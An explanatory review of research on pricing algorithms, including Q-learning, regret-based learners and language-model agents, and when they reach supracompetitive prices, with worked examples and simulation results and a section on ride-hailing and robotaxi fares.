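# Competition and Collusion Among Pricing Algorithms, and What They Mean for Fares and Riders

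## What competition and collusion mean when software sets prices

Algorithmic pricing means using software to set or adjust prices, often many times a day and without a person approving each change. Airlines and hotels have priced this way for decades. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025), a background note for competition authorities, describes programs that forecast demand from data on prices, sales and stock, estimate how different prices would affect revenue or profit, allow for competitors' likely responses, and apply the best price in close to real time. Some newer programs learn by trying a price, recording the profit and adjusting. Adoption seems to be rising fast. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) cites research in which the share of pricing jobs that are AI jobs grew more than tenfold after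 2010, and names Delta and Virgin Atlantic among the airlines that have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools.

Economists and regulators worry about what happens when several firms in the same market use software to set prices. Each program is designed to increase its own firm's profit. Two such programs might compete prices down, or they might settle on high prices without anyone at either firm telling them to. To tell these outcomes apart, economists need a benchmark for the competitive price.

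### A market with two firms

Much of the research uses the same simple market model, which economists call repeated Bertrand competition. Two firms sell similar products. In each period, both firms choose a price at the same time, customers respond, and each firm sees both prices and its own profit.

Customers in the model follow what economists call logit demand. Each customer compares the two products with an outside option, which means buying from neither firm (for a traveller, taking the bus). Tastes differ, so a slightly cheaper product wins more customers without winning all of them. If firm 1 charges p₁ and firm 2 charges p₂, firm 1's share of customers is

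q₁ = exp((a − p₁)/μ) / [exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ) + 1]

Here, a measures the quality of the products and μ measures how much tastes vary. As μ shrinks towards zero, the products become perfect substitutes and everyone buys the cheaper one. The 1 in the denominator stands for the outside option, which is buying from neither firm. Without it, two firms could raise prices together and never lose a sale.

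The competitive price, or Nash price, is the price at which neither firm gains by changing its own price in a single round, given its rival's. When both firms have the same cost c, it satisfies p = c + μ/(1 − q), where q is one firm's share. The monopoly price is the price a single owner of both firms would set to maximise their joint profit, and it satisfies p = c + μ/(1 − 2q). The formulas differ because a separate firm loses every customer who leaves its product, while an owner of both products loses only those who choose the outside option.

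*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) made this market standard with simulations that set a = 2, c = 1 and μ = 0.25, and many later studies kept those values. With them, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. The other figures below follow from the demand formula, assuming a market with one unit of customers.

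| Price both firms charge | Profit of each firm | Δ | Customers who buy from neither | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 0.223 | 0 | 6% | 0.715 |
| 1.75 | 0.317 | 0.82 | 16% | 0.465 |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 1 | 27% | 0.327 |

The column headed Δ is the profit gain, the yardstick most simulation studies report:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

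A Δ of 0 means the firms earn what competitors would earn, and a Δ of 1 means they earn as much as a monopolist. Δ can fall below zero if prices drop under the competitive level. It measures profit, which does not rise in step with price. A price of 1.75 is about 61% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, but it gives the firms 82% of the extra profit, because profit flattens out as the price nears the monopoly level. Some studies instead report how far the price has moved between those two levels. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) does this for the same market, so comparing its index directly with another study's Δ makes the two sets of agents seem more different than they are.

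Neither index measures harm to buyers. For that economists use consumer surplus, what buyers would have been willing to pay less what they paid. Under logit demand it has a compact form:

CS = μ · ln(Σ exp((a − p)/μ) + 1)

The sum runs over the products on sale. With none on sale, the formula gives μ · ln(1) = 0, so it measures how much better off customers are than with only the outside option.

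A move from the competitive to the monopoly price cuts consumer surplus by 54%, from 0.715 to 0.327. Customers lose 0.388 and the two firms together gain 0.229, so neither side receives the remaining 0.159. Most of the customers' loss, about 0.330, is the extra money that the remaining buyers pay the firms. The 0.159 is lost because 21 customers in every hundred stop buying. They lose the benefit they had from the product, and the firms lose the margin they earned on them. At a price of 1.75, the effect is smaller, and customers lose 0.250 (about 35% of their surplus) while the firms gain 0.188.

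### High prices, collusion and agreements

A supracompetitive price is any price above the competitive one, whatever its cause, so it need not involve coordination. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, gives the example of firms that lobby the government for a legal price floor. The floor keeps prices high without giving any firm leverage over the others.

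Without something like a price floor, high prices are hard to keep up because each firm is tempted in every period to undercut the other. In the two-firm market, suppose both firms charge the monopoly price of 1.92 and earn 0.337 each. If one cuts its price to about 1.66, its share rises from 36% to 62% of customers and its profit for that period rises to 0.412. Its rival, still charging 1.92, earns 0.201, less than it would under ordinary competition.

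Punishment can remove the temptation to undercut. If both firms charge the monopoly price until one of them goes lower, and the competitive price forever after, a firm that undercuts gains 0.074 in profit once and loses 0.115 in every later period. With these numbers, undercutting stops being worthwhile once the discount factor δ, the weight a firm gives to next period's profit relative to this period's, exceeds about 0.4. Calvano and colleagues report the same threshold. Their simulated firms use a δ of 0.95, so they have ample reason to hold the high price, provided each expects the other to follow the rule.

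Economists have used "collusion" to mean this kind of arrangement since the 1960s. Harrington defines it as firms' shared use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping its price high and punish it for cutting. The defining feature, in his account, is that one firm's price today affects its rivals' prices tomorrow. Collusion is tacit when firms reach it without any agreement or communication.

Some researchers use a broader definition. Fish and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" for any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without a human designing it. Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025), in *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, object that machine-learning papers often apply the word to any price above the competitive benchmark, including prices that come from unstable or unfinished learning. The broad usage is still defensible.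 *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes the argument that consumers are harmed by high prices, not by the strategies behind them. The surplus formula supports this argument because it includes prices but not firms' reasons for choosing them.

The cause of a high price still affects whether it will last. Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would soon drop a program that kept prices high only because it had failed to learn to undercut, so it would be of little concern to a competition authority. This is only partly convincing. Harrington describes two managers who each install a learning program, see profits rise above their old level, and keep it. Neither can see that a better program might have earned more. In the example above, a manager whose profit has risen from 0.223 to 0.317 has little reason to be dissatisfied with the software. The threat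 to that profit is a rival with better software. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (Cho and Williams, 2024) and *Learning to Charge More* (2025) both show that, in theory, high prices can also persist without punishment. Researchers disagree about which explanation fits the best-known simulations. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduce the high prices that Calvano and colleagues found but reject their account of the punishment.

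Competition law in the United States and the European Union prohibits firms from agreeing to limit competition, and in practice American courts look for evidence that the firms communicated. Tacit collusion without communication is generally lawful, however much it costs consumers. Firms can also use software to carry out an unlawful agreement. The OECD describes poster sellers on Amazon's marketplace who agreed on prices and then wrote code to make their pricing programs keep to the deal, which the authorities treated as ordinary price-fixing. The law is unsettled when each firm buys or builds its own software and prices rise without any communication between the firms.

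### How the software arrives at a price

Harrington describes a learning price-setter as having a pricing rule, which turns the current situation into a price, and a learning procedure, which changes the rule according to the profit it brings in. A manager picks the goal and the type of program but may then be unable to predict or explain the price. The research covers three main types of program. In the studies described here, none is given the demand formula, so each has to learn how customers react from the market's response.

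**Q-learning** keeps a table. In the version that Calvano and colleagues use, each firm can choose among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, and a "situation" is the pair of prices that the two firms charged in the previous period. That makes 225 situations and 3,375 cells, one for every combination of a situation and a price. Each cell holds a running estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price in that situation. To set a price, the program looks up the current situation and takes the price with the highest estimate. After the period ends it corrects the one cell it used:

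Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [π + δ · max Q(s′, a′)]

In this formula, a is the price charged (it was product quality in the demand formula), s is the situation at the time, π is the resulting profit, and s′ is the new situation. The maximum is taken over the prices a′ available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose a cell holds 5.00, the firm earns 0.31, and the best cell in the new situation holds 5.20. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the new estimate is 0.31 + 0.95 × 5.20 = 5.25, so the cell moves from 5.00 to about 5.04, and the other 3,374 cells stay the same.

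The program also has to try prices that look bad, or it would never correct an estimate that is too low. At first it picks prices at random, and the chance of a random pick then falls over time. In the representative experiment of Calvano and colleagues, that chance halves about every 173,000 periods. Learning therefore takes a very long time, and while one program is still experimenting, the other is trying to learn about a rival whose behaviour keeps changing. Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy in a fixed environment, under suitable conditions, but there is no such general guarantee when two programs learn against each other.

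**Deep reinforcement learning** replaces the table with a neural network, a large adjustable formula. The simplest form, the deep Q-network, estimates the same values as the table and still picks from a fixed list of prices. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, uses a more elaborate design, soft actor-critic, with two kinds of network. The critic estimates long-run profit from the previous prices and a candidate price. The actor uses the previous prices to set the centre and width of a bell curve over possible new prices. During training, the firm draws its price at random from that curve. The critic's estimates then shift towards the profits the firm observed, and the actor's curve shifts towards prices with high estimated profit. Once training stops, the firm charges the price at the centre of the curve.

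A Q-learning program with a table treats 1.70 and 1.74 as unrelated labels, so experience with one price doesn't change its estimate for the other. A network updates its estimates for neighbouring prices together, which affects how fast it learns. Frick's program also learns where to experiment, so it can vary its price widely in unfamiliar situations and hardly at all in familiar ones. It maximises average profit per period. Frick uses no discount factor in the learning because, with half-hour periods, even a δ of 0.99 would make profit a year away worth about 10⁻⁷⁷ of profit today.

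**A language-model pricing agent** works from text. In Fish and colleagues' set-up, each firm sends a fresh prompt every period to a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The prompt contains an instruction to maximise the firm's long-run profit, the cost of the product, a price ceiling, and the last 100 periods of all firms' prices and the firm's own sales and profit. The model returns an explanation, some notes headed "plans" and "insights", and a price. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the notes go into the next period's prompt. The agent adapts only through this text, while the network's own settings stay fixed. It therefore needs no training period in the market, and it starts with whatever its general training contained about business, competition and price wars. The wording of the instruction is also part of the pricing technology, so competition lawyers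 may have to inspect it.

It is hard to say how closely any of this resembles the programs in commercial use, because firms seldom disclose details of their pricing software. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* finds no evidence that Q-learning, the most studied method, is especially widespread in practice. Researchers like it because it has few settings and they can inspect its table.

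### What is different about a ride

Shared mobility covers ride-hailing, in which a platform such as Uber matches passengers with drivers, and robotaxi services, in which an operator runs its own fleet of self-driving cars. Software sets fares in both. The two-firm market above leaves out much of what affects those fares.

A ride-hailing platform charges riders and pays drivers, and it needs to attract both. Lower pay means fewer drivers on the road and longer waits, which drive riders away. Many riders and drivers also multi-home, meaning that they use more than one platform, so a platform that raises fares or cuts pay may quickly lose them to a competitor. Because a platform deals with both groups, it can use its market power against riders, drivers or both, and a study that looks only at fares will miss part of the effect. Robotaxi operators have no drivers to attract, but they have to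 buy and maintain the cars themselves.

Riders care about waiting time as well as fares. A rider who values time at $20 an hour would prefer a $12 ride after a three-minute wait to an $11 ride after a nine-minute wait, because adding the value of the time spent waiting brings the totals to $13 and $14. If two companies split the cars that one company used to run, each company's nearest free car will be further away on average. Competition can therefore lower fares but lengthen waits, and its effect on consumer surplus depends on which change matters more to riders.

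Operators also have to keep their cars where the passengers are. An evening's trips carry vehicles away from the districts where the next riders are waiting, and moving them back costs money and earns nothing. *Competitive Multi-Operator Reinforcement Learning for Joint Pricing and Fleet Rebalancing* (Toft, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) includes this problem in a simulated market with two robotaxi operators. Every three minutes, each operator sets a fare level for each district and decides how to spread its idle cars across the city. It can see the fares its rival just charged, but not the rival's cars or demand. Riders choose between the operators and another form of transport by a logit rule much like the one above, except that it includes travel time and depends on the rider's wage. A dollar of fare weighs twice as heavily on a rider earning half the average wage as on one earning the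 average. Riders who have waited six minutes without a car give up. Waiting has no other effect in the model, so riders are not swayed by a four-minute wait with one operator and a one-minute wait with the other, as real passengers surely would be.

The need for cars can also limit what an operator gains by undercutting a rival. In the two-firm example, the firm that cut its price to 1.66 went from serving 36% of customers to serving 62%. To do that, a robotaxi operator would need roughly 70% more trips from its fleet, with cars reaching the right corners within a few minutes. If it has no spare cars, undercutting attracts passengers it cannot serve. The same shortage weakens punishment, since a rival that retaliates with low fares also needs cars to take the business away.

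## What theory says about when algorithms reach high prices

The threat of a return to competitive prices can sustain any high price if firms are patient enough, and economists state the general condition in terms of three profits. Let π_C be what each firm earns while both keep the price high, π_D what a firm earns in the one period when it undercuts, and π_N what each earns at the competitive price. Keeping the price high for good is worth π_C/(1 − δ) and undercutting is worth π_D + δπ_N/(1 − δ), so no firm gains by undercutting when

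δ ≥ (π_D − π_C) / (π_D − π_N)

For the monopoly price in the two-firm market, this threshold is the roughly 0.4 given earlier, and real firms' discount factors are well above it. A firm that values next year's profit at 95% of this year's would have a discount factor below 0.4 only if each price stayed fixed for about 18 years. With daily repricing, its discount factor is above 0.999.

Patient firms could sustain many different prices under this condition, so it doesn't determine which one they will charge. A shared price of 1.75, for example, needs a δ of only about 0.22. Firms could also charge the competitive price in every period, which is an equilibrium at any discount factor. High prices are therefore easy to sustain once each firm expects the other to keep to them, but it is much harder to say whether pricing software would reach them. Theorists have looked for extra assumptions that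 would answer that question.

### Algorithms that rivals can read

In *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, Salcedo (2016) assumes that a firm cannot change its algorithm for a while and that its rival can read the algorithm before choosing its own. Together, these assumptions rule out the competitive outcome.

A two-day example shows why. Each day, two firms choose a high or a low price. Each firm earns 2 if both prices are high and 1 if both are low. If the prices differ, the firm with the lower price earns 3 and the other earns nothing. Firm 1 installs a program that charges the low price on the first day. On the second day, the program copies firm 2's first-day price. Firm 2 reads the program and knows that firm 1 will replace it overnight with probability x.

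If firm 2 starts low, it earns 1 on the first day. On the second day it earns 1 if the program is still there and at most 3 if it isn't, so its expected total is at most 2 + 2x. If firm 2 starts high, it earns nothing on the first day, but the program then copies the high price and firm 2 can undercut it, so its expected total is at least 3 − 2x. Starting high is therefore better whenever x is below 1/4, and firm 1 then makes at least 3 over the two days, compared with 2 under competition. Either firm can install such a program, so either can earn more than the competitive profit.

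In the full model, customers arrive at random moments and each firm gets occasional, random chances to revise its algorithm. A firm can install a program that charges one of a profitable pair of prices as long as the rival charges the other, and otherwise drops its price to zero for good. A rival that reads this program, and expects it to stay in place, earns most by charging the other price. Salcedo proves that if customers arrive often and revisions are rare, then in every equilibrium the firms' joint profits are very likely to be close to the monopoly level once both have had a chance to revise.

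The result depends mostly on the assumption that a firm can read its rival's algorithm. Firms usually see each other's prices but not their code. A rival could work out a simple copying rule from a few weeks of prices, but it could hardly do so for a neural network, whose response to a price that hasn't come up before is unpredictable.

### Faster repricing

A firm may not need to read its rival's code if it knows that the rival will react quickly. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, model firms that reprice at different speeds. They start from about 3.6 million hourly price observations for allergy medicines, collected from five large American online retailers between April 2018 and October 2019. Two retailers could change a price within the hour, one repriced daily, and two repriced weekly. In the three days after one of the weekly retailers changed a price,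 the two fastest changed their own prices for the same product 13% and 34% more often than usual. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

In the model, these gaps arise without collusion. Suppose a retailer that sets prices weekly considers a price cut. Its fast rival will respond within hours, and the rival's new price will stand for the rest of the week, so the cut will win few customers. The slow firm therefore keeps its price higher than it would if both firms set prices simultaneously, and the fast firm sets a somewhat lower price and earns more. The fast firm charges whatever is most profitable given the slow firm's price and is not punishing anyone.

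Brown and MacKay fitted a version of the model to the five retailers and compared it with simultaneous pricing. In the simulation, differences in technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and cut consumer surplus by 4%. The price gaps in the data could have other causes, since shoppers may be willing to pay more at one retailer for reasons unrelated to its software. The result still matters because regulators searching for punishment strategies would find none here.

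The effects can be much larger if the fast firm also commits to its algorithm for a long time. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) works through an example with linear demand and no costs, in which the rival cares only about its current-period profit.

| Advantage of the firm with the algorithm | Its price | Rival's price | Its profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
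| None (competitive prices) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Long commitment only | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Instant reaction only | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Both | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
| Joint monopoly | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With both advantages, the firm charges 1.93 as long as its rival charges 2.15. If the rival chooses any other price p, the algorithm immediately switches to (2 + p)/3, the most profitable reply. The rival earns about 0.76 by charging 2.15 and about the same from its best alternative, 1.14, so it gains nothing by refusing. The rival ends up charging more than a monopolist would but earning barely more than under competition. The classical condition would rule out high prices here, because the rival ignores the future and so has a discount factor of zero.

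The rival does not have to understand the threat for prices to rise. Brown and MacKay also consider a rival that tries small price changes and moves in whichever direction raises its own profit. When two such learners set prices simultaneously, they reach the competitive price. But a fast algorithm answers each trial cut with an immediate cut of its own, which makes cutting less profitable, so the learner's price drifts upwards. The figures in the "both" row assume instant reaction and permanent commitment, so they represent the extreme case.

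### What a regret guarantee can deliver

Computer scientists have approached the problem from the other side, by asking which learning algorithms lead to competitive prices. They judge an algorithm by its regret, the profit it missed in hindsight. If the firm charged p_t in round t and its rival charged y_t, the firm's external regret after T rounds is

max over p of Σ π(p, y_t) − Σ π(p_t, y_t)

The first sum is what the best single price would have earned over all T rounds. An algorithm is no-regret if its external regret, divided by T, shrinks to zero as T grows, whatever the rival does. No-regret algorithms do not guarantee competitive behaviour, even if both firms use them.

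Suppose two sellers with no costs face one buyer per round, who takes the cheaper offer and will pay up to $8. The sellers always charge the same price and split the sale. They charge $1 in four rounds, $2 in two, $4 in one and $8 in one, so each earns $10 over the eight rounds. If one seller had charged a fixed price while the other's prices stayed the same, it would have earned at most just under $8, whether by charging just under $8 and winning one round, just under $4 and winning two, just under $2 and winning four, or just under $1 and winning all eight. Neither seller therefore regrets not having charged a fixed price, although the average price is $2.50 and competition would have driven it close to zero.

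What both sellers should regret is that they never undercut. In the $8 round, a price of $7.99 would have earned nearly twice as much, and the same is true at every other price they used. Swap regret captures this. It replaces the single price p with a rule φ that names a substitute for each price the firm charged:

max over φ of Σ π(φ(p_t), y_t) − Σ π(p_t, y_t)

If this quantity, divided by T, shrinks to zero for both sellers, average prices become competitive in the standard models of price competition. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) explains why in terms of equilibrium. It shows that when every price a seller uses is a best response to what its rivals do at that price, the joint pattern of prices is a correlated equilibrium. The paper bases its proposed audit of pricing software on this property.

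A weaker guarantee is enough for some common algorithms to reach competitive prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies "mean-based" learners, which rarely choose a price whose average past profit is clearly below that of another price. They include multiplicative weights, a textbook method that shifts probability towards prices that have done well. When both sellers use mean-based no-regret algorithms and the cheaper seller takes the whole market, prices converge to the competitive level. The proof eliminates prices from the top down. The highest price always does worse than some lower one, so both learners abandon it. The next price down is then the highest in use, and they abandon it for the same reason.

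### High prices without threats

These results hold only if both sellers have the guarantee. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show how high prices can get when only one seller has it. In their main model, demand is fixed, costs are zero, the seller with the lower price makes every sale, and prices range from just above 0 to 1. The competitive price is close to 0 and the monopoly price is 1.

Suppose one seller picks its price uniformly at random from 0 to 1 each round, ignoring the other's price. The other seller, the learner, uses any no-regret algorithm. If the learner charges p, it wins with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average, so it learns to charge about 0.5. It then earns 0.25 per round and the random seller earns 0.125, so buyers pay 0.375 on average. The learner's price stays up without threats from either seller, because the random seller often charges a high price and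 so gives the learner little reason to go lower.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that this result extends beyond random pricing. As long as the second seller earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, the average price stays at a fixed fraction of the monopoly price, however finely the sellers can divide the price range. The learner also gains. A rival that averages a profit of c must charge at least c/2 in a good share of rounds, and the learner could have undercut it in those rounds with a fixed price just below c/2. Since the learner has no regret, it must have earned at least roughly what that fixed price would have earned. The fractions in the proof are small, but numerical calculations put the average price at about 0.74 when the second seller uses its best fixed mix of prices.

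That mix and a no-swap-regret learner form an equilibrium in the choice of algorithms, so neither seller could do noticeably better by installing different software. This contradicts the view, held by Calvano and colleagues among others, that high prices without punishment must come from a failure to optimise. The seller with the fixed mix does have regret, and *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) points out that a regret-based audit would therefore catch it. It has regret because it would have earned more by undercutting the learner's past prices, if those prices had stayed the same. But the learner would have responded to the undercutting.

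Buyers in the model have no outside option and never walk away, which makes high prices easier to reach. The theorem extends to logit demand only when customers are sensitive enough to price differences and, again, have no outside option. In the model, each seller also sees the probability of each price its rival might have charged in a round, which is more than a real competitor would know.

### Learners that ignore their rivals

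Many sellers don't track competitors' prices. They fit a curve to their own prices and sales, as a monopolist would, and several researchers have suggested that this mistake could keep prices high. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) tests this idea in a market where random shocks affect demand and sellers experiment by adding small random changes to their prices.

One of their examples has demand of 2.5 minus the seller's own price plus 0.4 times its rival's. With no costs, the competitive price is about 1.56 and the monopoly price about 2.08. Suppose the two sellers' prices have always risen and fallen together. When a seller raises its price by 1, it loses 1 unit of sales from its own increase and gains 0.4 from its rival's, so it sees a drop of only 0.6. It concludes that its customers are less sensitive to price than they are, and charges more. If h is the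 average change in the rival's price that goes with a change of 1 in the seller's own, both sellers end up at

price = 2.5 / (1.6 − 0.4h)

The formula gives the competitive price when the prices are unrelated (h = 0) and the monopoly price when they move in step (h = 1), even though neither seller has tried to cooperate or knows what the other charges.

Independent experiments break the link between the two prices, so the outcome depends on how much the sellers experiment. If both gradually stop experimenting, h depends on chance events early on, and prices can settle anywhere in a range. In Wu and Zeevi's simulations, most runs ended above the competitive price when the two sellers experimented at the same rate, but clustered around the competitive price when the rates were unequal. If both keep experimenting indefinitely, prices converge to the competitive level. The proof requires experiments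 that are large relative to the influence of rivals' prices, but prices also converged in all 18 simulated settings that violated this requirement, mostly by a wide margin.

Wu and Zeevi also argue that ignoring rivals is a poor strategy. A seller that experiments much more than the others learns to respond well to their prices, while the others keep making mistakes, so each seller has a reason to experiment more. Constant experiments cost money and leave sellers with less than the competitive profit. Sellers that track rivals' prices reach the competitive profit without that cost. Wu and Zeevi therefore describe high prices in this market as "failures to learn".

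That argument is strongest for a seller that knows it could do better. Two sellers whose experiments have tapered off at a high price are in the same position as the satisfied managers in Harrington's example. Wu and Zeevi argue that strategic sellers would race to experiment, but the fitted curves alone would not cause that race.

### Sellers that share a language model

Prices also move together when two sellers take advice from the same source. In *LLM Collusion*, Cao and Hu (2026) describe two sellers that ask the same pre-trained language model whether to charge a high or a low price, and follow its answer. In each round, the model is in either a high-price or a low-price mode, which is the same for both sellers. The probability of the high-price mode is θ, the model's leaning. Each seller's answer matches the mode with probability ρ, called output fidelity, and the errors are independent.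 From time to time, the provider retrains the model on both sellers' prices and profits, which raises θ if high prices have earned more than low ones and lowers it if they have earned less.

A parameter r between 1 and 2 measures how profitable high prices are. When r = 1.5, the two sellers earn 3 each if both charge the high price and 2 each if both charge the low price. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 3.5 and the other earns 1.5. Each seller therefore earns more by charging the low price, whichever price the rival charges.

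The retraining data can suggest the opposite. When θ is one half and ρ is 0.9, the sellers nearly always receive the same answer, so when one charges a high price, the other usually does too. High prices then earn an average of 2.73 and low prices 2.27, so retraining raises θ. When ρ is 0.6 instead, the answers often differ, high prices earn an average of 2.28 and low prices 2.72, and retraining lowers θ. As with sellers that ignore their rivals, the learner mistakes a correlation between prices for an effect of its own price.

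Cao and Hu find the fidelity at which the outcome changes:

ρ_c = (1 + √((2 − r)/r)) / 2

For r = 1.5, the threshold for the fidelity ρ is about 0.79. Below this threshold, the model ends up recommending low prices whatever its initial leaning, θ. Above it, there are two stable outcomes, and the starting value of θ determines which one the model reaches. At ρ = 0.9, a model that starts with θ below about 0.08 drifts to low prices. From any higher start, θ settles near 0.92 and each seller receives a high-price recommendation about 84% of the time. With perfect fidelity (ρ = 1), every starting value of θ strictly between 0 and 1 leads to high prices.

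Firms that want consistent advice from a language model reduce the randomness in its output, which raises ρ. Cao and Hu also show that if a model already leans far enough towards high prices, retraining it less often makes a collusive outcome more likely. Each round of retraining then draws on more data, so a run of unusual results is less likely to tip the model towards low prices.

The feedback loop is the least certain part of this account. The provider would have to collect prices and profits from competing sellers and train the model on them, rewarding whichever price earned more. The model would also have to be in the same internal mode when it answered two separate requests, which would probably contain different costs and sales histories. The high prices that Fish and colleagues found can't have come from such a loop, because the models' settings never changed during their experiments.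 A shared leaning from general training is more plausible. Cao and Hu argue that this leaning could extend to rival providers, whose models learn from much the same texts. However, experiments in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) suggest that differences between agents usually bring high prices down.

### Which outcome, and how fast

Several of these models can produce either high or competitive prices, depending on factors that are hard to observe. When sellers share a language model, the outcome depends on the model's initial leaning, which sellers cannot see. When sellers ignore their rivals, the outcome can depend on luck. Wu and Zeevi show three runs of the same market, with the same rule for experimenting, that ended near the competitive price, near the monopoly price and in between. The convergence theorems above do not cover Q-learning, so theory does not settle whether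 two Q-learning programs will learn to reward and punish each other.

Theory is even less informative about how quickly prices converge. The proof for mean-based learners gives an upper bound on convergence time, but with 20 possible prices that bound includes a factor of about 10⁷⁸. Actual convergence may be far faster, but the proof doesn't show whether it is. Most of the theorems describe where prices go in an unchanging market as the number of periods grows without limit, whereas a program that reprices every hour gets 8,760 periods in a year, during which costs, products and competitors all change.

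## Simulations with Q-learning and the dispute over them

Theorists cannot yet predict what two Q-learning programs will charge when each learns against the other, so economists run the programs in simulated markets and record the prices. Calvano and colleagues ran the best-known simulations, using the two-firm logit market and the 15-price program described above. Each program starts by valuing each price as if its rival would always choose prices at random. In period t it picks a random price with probability exp(−βt), so a larger β makes experimentation fade faster.

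Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of β and the learning rate α, using 100 values of each. A session paired two untrained programs and ended once neither program's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions reached that point, after about 400,000 periods when the programs experimented little and several million when they experimented a lot. The average in the middle of the range was 850,000 periods, which would take 97 years with hourly repricing or about 19 months with repricing every minute.

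Once the programs had settled, the average profit gain Δ was between 0.70 and 0.90 for every combination. Prices were almost always above the competitive level and rarely as high as the monopoly price. In the experiment that Calvano and colleagues examine most closely (α = 0.15, β = 0.000004), Δ averaged 0.85, so profits were about 44% higher than under competition. In 64% of those sessions each firm ended on a constant price, though the two firms charged the same price in only 28%. In the other 36% of sessions, prices repeated in short cycles.

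High prices could mean that the programs had failed to learn, so Calvano and colleagues tested what happened when the programs had less reason to collude. Programs that could not see past prices, and so could not punish a price cut, made only modest profit gains. When the programs could see past prices but gave less weight to the future, Δ fell steadily, reaching 0.16 at a discount factor of 0.35. Even 0.16 overstates the collusion, because the lowest available price above the competitive one already gives a Δ of about 0.12.

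They also worked out the most profitable reply to each program's final pricing rule. In about half the sessions of the main experiment, both programs were making that reply at the prices they had reached. On average, a program gave up only 0.2% of its profit by doing something else.

### The forced price cut

To find out why neither program undercuts the other, Calvano and colleagues let a session settle, then forced one program to charge a lower price for one period. After that, both programs followed their learned rules again.

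In the sessions where both firms had settled at 1.78, the most common shared price, each firm earns 0.322 per period by the demand formula. The most profitable one-period cut is to about 1.60, which raises the cheater's profit to 0.354. In the next period the rival cuts its price by about 13%, to 1.54, and the cheater charges slightly more, so each earns roughly 0.25. In that period alone, the cheater loses more than twice what it gained. Prices then climb back gradually, and in most cases the punishment is over after five to seven periods.

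The cut lowers the cheater's total discounted profit by 3% to 4%. With a discount factor of 0.95, a steady stream of profit is worth 20 times one period's profit, so the loss is between 60% and 80% of one period's profit. Across all sessions, the cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

The size of the cut makes little difference to the response. If the cheater lowers its price only from 1.78 to 1.74, the rival still drops to about 1.54, and the cheater drops to about 1.55 at the same time. Calvano and colleagues see this fall well below the initial cut as evidence of punishment, since prices that were merely drifting back to their resting point after a disturbance would not be expected to move further away first.

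The simulations never produced the permanent punishment described in the textbook example. The programs experiment constantly while they learn, so a rule of never returning to high prices would have kept both at low prices after the first random cut. In 92% of sessions, prices returned to their long-run level from all 225 possible starting points.

Calvano and colleagues then changed the market in various ways, one at a time.

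| Change to the market | Average Δ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Three firms | 0.64 |
| Four firms | 0.56 |
| One firm's cost is 0.5 instead of 1 | 0.76 |
| One firm's cost is 0.25 instead of 1 | 0.71 |
| Random demand shocks, smaller | 0.80 |
| Random demand shocks, larger | 0.70 |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |

The figures for three and four firms probably understate the profits the programs could reach. A third firm enlarges each program's table from 3,375 cells to about 50,000, and a fourth to more than 750,000, while the amount of experimentation stays the same. With more experimentation, three firms reached a Δ of about 0.75. Even without the extra experimentation, profits fell more slowly as firms were added than they did in most experiments with people.

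Cost differences lowered Δ mainly because of how the firms divided the gains. The highest joint profit would require the low-cost firm to take most of the customers, which would leave the high-cost firm little to gain from cooperating. The programs instead settled on prices that favoured the high-cost firm. When the firms' costs were 0.5 and 1, the high-cost firm's profit rose about 27% more, relative to its competitive level, than the low-cost firm's.

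Random entry weakened punishment the most. Both programs were making the most profitable reply in fewer than 10% of those sessions, and a sizable share of forced price cuts were profitable.

### Taking turns and hidden rivals

Two firms' programs are unlikely to reprice at the same moment. In *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, Klein (2018) has two Q-learning programs take turns setting prices. The products are identical, so the cheaper firm serves the whole market, and each program responds only to its rival's current price. With seven possible prices from 0 to 1, each program's table of learned values has 49 cells, one for each combination of its rival's price and its own.

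Klein simulated the market 1,000 times, for 500,000 periods each. In 667 runs, the firms earned more than the competitive benchmark and neither could have gained by changing its pricing rule. In 241 of these, both charged the monopoly price of 0.5. When Klein forced one firm to cut its price in those 241 runs, the two firms undercut each other for several periods, and the price then jumped straight back to 0.5. The firm that cut first lost more than it had gained.

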